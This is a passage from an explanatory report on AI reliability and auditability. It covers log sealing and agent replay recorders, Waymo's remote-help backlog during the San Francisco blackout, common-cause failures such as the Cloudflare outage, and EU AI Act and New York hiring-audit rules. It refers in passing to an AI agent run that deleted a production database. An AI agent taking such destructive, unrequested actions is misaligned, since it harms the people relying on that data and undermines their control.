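If the forger changes only the amount, the second entry no longer matches its stored seal of 840. If the forger replaces that seal with 200, the third entry fails because its seal of 280 depends on the 840. The forger can recalculate every seal, but this changes the final one from 280 to 800. An auditor who has only the altered log will not notice, but comparing the final seal with a copy of the original 280 kept elsewhere reveals the change.

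The toy rule is easy to cheat, since an approval of €1,040 also gives 840. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash. A *digital signature* on the final seal also shows that the holder of a particular key signed it. But a company that holds both the log and the key could rewrite the log and sign it again, so someone independent should keep a copy of the seal. Outsiders also need access to the log, and the lack of it was the main obstacle in the Tesla case.

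Sealing a log can't show that it was complete or accurate when it was sealed. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a recorder that developers attach to an agent's model and tool calls. When the researchers deliberately attached it only to model calls, it missed all 120 tool events in the test.

Pollard can also check an action before it runs, and records a refusal if the action is unknown or lacks a required confirmation. If it can't reach its database, it refuses new steps or reports that their status is uncertain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with the opposite default, which lets the agent continue if recording fails. That keeps the service running but can leave a gap in the log. A shop might accept this for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but probably not for one that pays refunds.

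### Replaying a record and running the task again

In Pollard's strict replay, each step returns its recorded result instead of repeating the original operation. A strict replay of the PocketOS run would show the deletion request and Railway's response without deleting anything. If a step doesn't match the record, the replay stops.

A fresh run sends the prompts to the model again and calls the real tools. The result may differ because the model chooses tokens at random, the data has changed, or server load has altered the arithmetic. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls a fresh run "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Replay is useful for studying what happened in one particular run, but only fresh runs provide evidence of how often the agent would delete a database.

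A replay must also match each step to its place in the run. Suppose the refund agent checks a customer's balance before and after a payment. The two requests are identical but the answers differ, so a system that looks up results by request alone could return the wrong balance. Pollard identifies each step partly by the steps that led to it. In Syed and Silaghi's tests, a simpler system that ignored this history made 930 unsafe matches.

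Pollard made no outside calls in 155 strict replays. It detected all 1,470 deliberate changes to sealed content and raised no false alarms on 120 permitted edits. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss about 0.2% of changes like those tested. The researchers chose the changes themselves, so an attacker might find others.

In the first round of tests with live commercial models, 128 of 162 trials ended in errors, mostly because the test software was incompatible with the model providers' systems. After repairs, 16 of 20 trials finished, but the researchers could not complete the planned series within their budget. All 24 completed trials that used Pollard produced a record that passed verification. No independent group has reproduced the results, and the tests of simultaneous use ran on a single machine.

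There is less evidence for the current version of NovaFabric. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports no new experiments and refers to a companion paper that evaluated an earlier release. The software has 16,721 automated test functions, which check that the code does what its developer intended. Researchers have not yet repeated the companion paper's evaluation on the features added since, including replaying recorded tool results.

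## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco blackout

Many AI systems pass difficult cases to a person, which works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's driverless cars to send so many requests for human help that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road while they waited.

### A power cut and 1,593 stops

A substation fire cut power to as many as 130,000 customers, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark.

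Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

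Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, give a fuller account. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also presents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
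| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again about the same car |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) both incorrectly report the number of stops as a number of cars.

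The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how many were caused by dark signals, but it leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but at two minutes or more each, they total at least 53 hours.

Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no wait that long. But this average doesn't show when the problems occurred. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours of the outage and a sharp change at about 5 pm. The city's records suggest the trouble started somewhat earlier, since firefighters had to move a car at the substation and dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 pm.

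SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four. City staff probably missed other incidents because they were busy with the emergency, though SFMTA concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

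According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately. Suspending rides prevented new trips but did not free the cars already stuck, which may be why reports peaked after the suspension. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

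### How a backlog forms

Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. Cars normally send 20 a minute, but in a blackout they send 120. The backlog then grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. A new request has to wait for staff to answer the 1,200 ahead of it, which takes 15 minutes. If requests arrive at a rate a, and staff answer at a lower rate s, the wait for a new request after t minutes is:

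wait = (a − s) × t / s

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop to 60 a minute after half an hour, staff reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another hour to clear it.

Smaller outages give little warning of this. In the example, staff keep up with 70 requests a minute, and nobody could tell from the waiting times that 120 would overwhelm them. Waymo says its confirmation rules date from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, as one would expect of a system still below its limit.

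The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car probably sends no new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off. Suppose 2,000 cars each need an answer after about 17 minutes of driving, which gives the same 120 requests a minute at first. The backlog settles at about 670 cars, a third of the fleet, and each car waits just over eight minutes. If the cars need help half as often, they send at most 60 requests a minute and no lasting backlog forms. Reducing the need for help can therefore work much faster than hiring staff.

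KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That could be plenty when cars need help independently of one another. If each car needed help 1% of the time (another invented figure), about 30 would need it at once, and the chance that more than 70 did would be about one in ten billion. But a blackout affects many cars at the same time, so their requests aren't independent. If a quarter of the 829 cars in the affected area had asked for help together, there would have been about 207 requests for 70 operators, even with all of them on duty.

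Waymo's other human safeguards were overloaded too. Michele Riva, a passenger whose car stopped a minute from his destination, tried customer support for about three minutes before walking home. According to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in requests for remote assistance also delayed its answers on the first-responder hotline. Someone who wanted to report that remote assistance had failed therefore had to use another safeguard that was failing for the same reason.

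The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of a jam can't move even if it gets its answer first. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also considered a loss of wireless service, which several experts suspected at the time. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but doesn't show how well its system ordered the requests.

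### Whether stopping was a safe default

Riva's car had good reason to stop, because many people were crossing a busy junction with no working lights and a wrong guess could have led it to hit one of them. Riva, who was inside, thought it was "better safe than sorry". Waymo attributes the confirmation requests to "an abundance of caution", and a short wait for a second opinion does little harm on an ordinary day.

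Smith objects that a stopped car is not necessarily in a safe state. Engineers use *minimal risk condition* to mean the stable state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for help belongs at level 4, the category for systems that do not rely on a person to take over. He thinks the car arguably belongs at level 3 if it instead pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

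The safety of a stop also depends on how long it lasts and how many other cars are stopping. A car that waits ten seconds at a junction is a minor nuisance, but one that waits 15 minutes in front of an ambulance is a hazard. If hundreds of cars stop, they can also block the routes drivers would use to get around it. Waymo's crash record, however good, doesn't include this kind of harm, because a delayed ambulance involves no collision.

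Stopping under uncertainty was therefore a reasonable default for one car but a poor plan for the fleet. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo could have kept the cautious default and withdrawn the cars sooner. It recalled some at about 3 pm but did not suspend rides until 55 minutes after the surge in requests began.

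A power cut was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, told Axios, "This is not an edge case," and pointed out that California loses power all the time.

### What Waymo changed and what it disclosed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. Waymo says it has added a way to prioritise urgent problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 it could not say how many people it had added.

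The blackout setting should greatly reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a check by remote workers. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can cross safely without that check, because remote workers had confirmed an unknown number of them. Even if the cars had made every crossing unaided and without harm, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 2,300 crossings.

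Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, at a conference with the regulator on 9 January, said the number of stops was confidential. Waymo published the number three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. The city still cannot see the detailed reports that Waymo files with the state, so it does not know where each car stopped or for how long. SFMTA wants this information for planning. Waymo points out that only an expert's review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. That is a fair warning about the totals, but it is also a reason to let someone other than Waymo examine them.

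California has since tightened its rules. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that when officials close an area electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Prompt answers won't always solve the problem, because remote operators sometimes cannot move the car, according to the fire department.

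Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge in gridlock and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm that day and then paused service at about 11 am. Acting early was an improvement on suspending service after the trouble had spread, but Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Neither event was a blackout, so neither shows whether the new setting for dark signals works.

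### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The San Francisco blackout was a common-cause failure. One fire knocked out traffic signals, cut power to Waymo's facilities, and increased the demand for ambulances and fire engines that the stopped cars then obstructed. Backups are much less useful in such an event than one would expect from their individual failure rates.

Engineers once hoped to make software dependable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 130 expected if they had failed independently.

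Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, summarise the later theory that programmers who never meet can make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. The students' program was small, and the tenfold excess may not apply to other software, but the experiment showed that separate development does not guarantee independent errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI systems built on the same model are worse off because they share components from the start. They cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

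Reliability engineers describe shared failures with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose that two services are each down for a fraction p of the time. If a common cause always takes down both, and their other failures are independent, the fraction of time when both are down is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each service is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both would be down at once 0.0025% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, that rises to about 0.05%, or 20 times as much.

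| Share of failures with a common cause | Time both services are down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 0.052% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22 hours |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third service with the same weakness prevents only about ten minutes of downtime a year, while removing the shared dependency would prevent more than four hours.

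β is hard to measure because shared failures are rare, and a company seldom has enough of them to count. Safety engineers often estimate it with a structured checklist instead. The simple formula also treats services with no known common cause as independent, which Knight and Leveson's result gives good reason to doubt.

### The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Police said that a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 of them and that nobody was injured, AP reported. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars.

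One passenger told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. He could open the doors, but traffic was passing too close for him to get out.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the loss of contact triggered an automatic stop. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause when service partly resumed in Wuhan's outlying districts after four months.

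More remote staff would have shortened the waits in San Francisco but, if the explanation is right, would not have helped in Wuhan, where the cars could not reach them. A draft Chinese safety standard described by 凤凰网科技 addresses both problems by requiring a car to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This could prevent a repetition if stopping on a ring road does not count as reasonable.

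China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April after the Baidu outage, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that some cities resumed issuing them only after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

A common cause of failure can also be a company that users have never heard of. Cloudflare carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, and its outage on 18 November 2025 affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and Sora. Claude also had trouble, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A shop that used ChatGPT with Claude as its backup could have lost both, even though different companies make them.

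Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the failure. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file listing the *features*, or traits of a request, that it uses to make this estimate. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that produced the file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the number of features above the software's limit of 200. That limit had seemed generous because the file normally listed about 60. The software crashed when it read the longer file.

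Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the file affected both. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many people as well. Like Knight and Leveson's programs, the two versions failed on the same input, though with different effects.

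The outage was also confusing to diagnose. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence. An automated test had detected a problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24.

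Most traffic was back by 14:30 and everything by 17:06, about five and a half hours after the trouble began. By the beta-factor calculation, two services that share a tenth of their failures would both be down for 4.6 hours a year, but a single outage at a shared supplier can last longer than that.

### How engineers test resilience

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. Testers of AI agents do this on a small scale when they make tool calls time out. Cloudflare's engineers could have triggered the crash immediately by giving a test machine a file with 201 features. The test would have taken little effort, but someone had to think of it first. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to review how each part of its traffic software fails.

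A *load test* increases demand until service suffers. Waymo could simulate its whole fleet in a city with a third of the traffic signals out, count the requests, and compare them with the number its staff can answer. The test has to go beyond the largest demand the company has seen, because the hypothetical staff who cope easily with 70 requests a minute fall steadily behind at 120. It should also continue after the original fault is fixed. After Cloudflare restored its network, a backlog of people trying to log in, many of them repeatedly, overloaded its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes.

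Drills test the people involved. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through what they would do at each point in an emergency. SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to hold such exercises with city agencies, and to practise on the road when an agency asks. Koopman recommends mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part. If a dispatcher had called the hotline during a simulated surge, the drill might have revealed the long waits before an ambulance was involved.

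All three methods work best on disturbances that someone has already imagined, usually one at a time. San Francisco's blackout combined dark signals with crowded streets, power cuts at Waymo's own facilities and an overloaded hotline. Cutting the connection to one car on a test track may show that it stops safely, but not what happens when 100 cars stop on a city's main roads. A full-scale test on public streets would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Staff also know when most drills will take place, so the best people may be on duty.

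Test results go out of date as a service grows. Waymo wrote its confirmation rules for a much smaller operation, and SFMTA wants companies to update their emergency plans whenever they add cars or expand their service area. A few successful drills are also weak evidence that a service can handle an emergency, especially one unlike the drills. San Francisco is preparing for a major earthquake, which could damage roads, cut off power and communications, and start fires at the same time.

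Nobody can list every disturbance, so some safeguards should respond to symptoms instead of causes. A company could automatically stop sending cars into an area whenever the wait for remote help exceeds two minutes, whether the reason is a blackout, a flood or a parade. In the invented example, the wait reaches that limit four minutes after the surge begins, when the backlog is 160 requests instead of 1,200. Waymo's new alert for requests about dark signals is a partial version of this safeguard, but it covers only one cause, and someone still has to act on it.

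## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

In most of the cases so far, the company that ran the system also decided what to record, what to test and what to tell outsiders. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes some of those decisions away from companies whose systems it classifies as high-risk. It covers auditability in some detail, reliability and resilience in general terms, and reproducibility hardly at all.

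### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product. Annex III lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration and the courts. The employment uses include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

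A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example if it only converts CVs to a common format. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must document its judgement that the exemption applies and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a tool that scores applicants is high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification coincided with the final text of the 2026 amendments.

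Most of the systems discussed earlier would fall outside the high-risk rules. Paying refunds and writing code are not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, and only a few articles of the Act apply to them directly. Lawmakers intend to add similar requirements to the vehicle rules.

### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, a year later than planned. The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

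The duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define those systems, so in practice the duties probably will not apply until those rules do.

Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For software that is updated every few weeks, how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

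### What the logs must contain and who keeps them

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The provider determines which events serve those purposes.

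The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for a hiring system, so its provider could argue that one entry for each batch of applications is enough, even though an investigator couldn't use that entry to find out why one applicant scored 64.

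Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Lawsuits can require data much later than that. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs asked for the crash data four years after the crash. A provider may need to keep its logs for more than six months to suit the system's purpose, but data protection law gives it a reason to delete personal data it no longer needs.

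The limit to logs "under their control" matters when a hiring system sends applications to another company's hosted model. The model company then holds the server records, as Anthropic did when Claude's answers got worse. Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A small provider may find it hard to negotiate good terms with a large model company.

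Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs. Authorities can demand the logs from a provider, but a rejected job applicant has no equivalent right under the Act. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation from the employer of the system's role in the decision.

### Accuracy, robustness and resilience to faults

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and how it was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect that level. Together, these disclosures come fairly close to a reliability claim with stated operating conditions.

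The provider still has to decide what accuracy means. For a hiring system, it could be agreement with experienced recruiters or success in predicting who does well in the job. Measuring agreement rewards the system for copying the recruiters' mistakes, while predictions of job performance can be checked only for applicants the employer hired.

Article 15 also does not require a margin of error, so a provider could report an accuracy of 90% without showing how uncertain that figure is. If the system agrees with recruiters on 900 of 1,000 test applications, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 92%. If only 50 of the applicants were over 60 and the system agreed with recruiters on 45 of them, its accuracy for that group is also 90%, but the interval runs from 79% to 96%.

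A high-risk system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve "robustness", though this report classes them as resilience measures. It doesn't set a recovery time or require the provider to declare one. A backup that runs on the same model as the main system would fit the article's wording, even though both could fail at the same time.

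### Whether anything must be reproducible

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group called it critical that AI systems' results be reproducible as well as reliable, and suggested that developers supply files so that others could repeat their tests. It also wanted systems to be auditable, and Verma and colleagues quote it as giving auditability "a key role" in accountability.

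The Act's binding duties include auditability, but no article requires a high-risk system to give the same output for the same input. Article 15 comes closest by requiring consistent performance, but this concerns the overall level of accuracy. A hiring system could keep its accuracy at 90% all year and still give the same CV a 71 on Monday and a 68 on Tuesday. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, that difference decides whether the applicant gets an interview. When Xin and colleagues varied a server's load, accuracy likewise stayed steady while answers changed.

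The 2026 amendments use the word "reproducible" in a new ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can also cover a system not intended to make such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate.

The Act does not require reproducibility, but lawmakers could have required providers to run a sample of inputs several times and declare how often the decision changes. This would have taken little effort. Requiring bit-for-bit repetition is harder to justify, because it used to take a lot of resources, breaks with every change of hardware, and does not correct a wrong score.

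### Quality management, monitoring and incident reports

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for how the company works. The system must cover 13 subjects, including how the provider manages changes to the AI system, which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often it runs them. The procedure for changes would be the relevant one for a company like Anthropic, which removed a workaround because engineers thought they no longer needed it. That procedure can require a test before anyone removes a safeguard, but someone still has to choose a test that would catch the fault.

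Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life after sale. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Without a mandatory template, authorities may find it harder to compare providers.

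Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. They must also investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A similar rule would have been useful in Florida, where switching on the Tesla's Autopilot computer could have destroyed the recording.

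### What the provider of a hiring system would have to do

Suppose a company (the provider) sells a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it to choose whom to interview. The examples in the table are reasonable ways to comply, but the Act leaves most of the specifics to the provider.

| Duty | What the provider might do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
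| Record events (Article 12) | Log the time, model version, application number, score and any change by a recruiter | Throughout the system's life |
| Keep logs (19) | Store the entries on its own servers | At least six months |
| Measure accuracy (15) | Compare scores with the judgements of a panel of recruiters | Before sale, then keep the level consistent |
| Test for faults (15) | Try reworded CVs, unreadable files and an outage at the model company | Before sale, then keep the level consistent |
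| Keep documents (11 and 18) | File the design, the test data and signed, dated test reports | Ten years after the system goes on sale |
| Manage quality (17) | Write down who approves a new model version and which tests they repeat | Throughout |
| Monitor use (72) | Ask employers how often recruiters overrule the score, and look for drift | Throughout the system's life |
| Report incidents (73) | Tell the authority if the system has marked down applicants for being pregnant | Within 15 days |

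The supermarket chain must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

If the provider keeps both for only the minimum period, the documents will outlast the logs by more than nine years. In the third year, an investigator could read how the provider tested the system before sale but might find no record of what the system did to a particular applicant.

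### How general words become tests

The Act relies on technical standards to give words such as "appropriate" a practical meaning. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, including those on logging and robustness. The new application dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

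International standards already cover some of the same topics. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can get certified to it. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from the same year, describes how to use mathematical proof to check a neural network's robustness. For example, engineers can try to prove that changing an applicant's work experience by less than a month never moves the score by more than one point. A separate ISO/IEC project on logging describes what information a log entry should contain. None of these gives a provider the legal presumption unless European bodies adopt it and the Official Journal lists it.

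Even with a good standard, someone has to set a threshold. Suppose testers reword 200 applications without changing their content, and 12 of them cross the interview cut-off. Whether that 6% rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does and what rate human recruiters would achieve on the same applications.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how the audit firm Eticas makes such choices. It follows one risk, that a model reveals personal data, from naming it to grading it. The measure is the share of attempts in which the model repeats an email address placed in its prompt. An early version of GPT-4 did this in 0% of attempts when the prompt contained no examples of such disclosure, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. Eticas grades by the worst result and gives the model an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three results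 would give 45% and hide how easily a few examples led the model to disclose the address.

The thresholds also depend on how the data leaks. The most serious category starts at 60% for an address in the prompt, but at 30% for one that the model memorised in training, because the user does not know that the memorised data is there. These are defensible judgements, but another firm could set 20% or 70%. Eticas discloses its thresholds for this example and keeps most of the others private, as part of the service it sells. The results came from a published benchmark, not from an audit of a client's system.

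### Who checks, and where the provider checks itself

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. The provider reviews its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

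*Notified bodies*, independent organisations approved by member states, carry out the outside checks before sale. Within Annex III, their role currently covers only biometric systems, according to the Omnibus, although Verma and colleagues describe them as evaluating hiring systems as well. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. For products in Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law. If that law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards, they can do so only if the standards or official specifications they follow also cover all the AI requirements.

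After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities can ask for its documents and logs. Fines for breaking the main duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through these authorities. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead. The office can enter business premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

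Self-assessment has advantages, because the provider knows the system best and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool in Europe. But it may mean that nobody outside the company looks at the evidence until something has gone wrong.

### What an audit duty achieved in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than the AI Act in one respect by requiring an independent audit of hiring tools. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has needed a bias audit less than a year old. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

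The audit compares selection rates between groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. A long-standing guideline in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The audit gives no evidence of reliability, because a useless tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group.

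In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published report may have broken the law, may not use such a tool, or may have read the definition narrowly.

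The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. Some of the 17 might be lawful, but the gap suggests the department was not looking hard enough.

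The law made public some audits that employers would probably have kept private. Its main weakness was its reliance on complaints from applicants, who usually can't tell that a tool rejected them. The AI Act classifies a hiring system by its intended purpose, which makes it harder for an employer to avoid the rules by redefining the system, and its fines are far larger. But it will also depend on authorities with enough staff to look for violations, and the late creation of those authorities was one reason for the delay.

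### How hidden choices can decide a result

An audit is a measurement and can fail. Suppose an auditor swaps male and female names on 200 CVs to see whether a hiring system's scores change. If a programming mistake keeps the new names from reaching the system, no score changes and the system looks fair.

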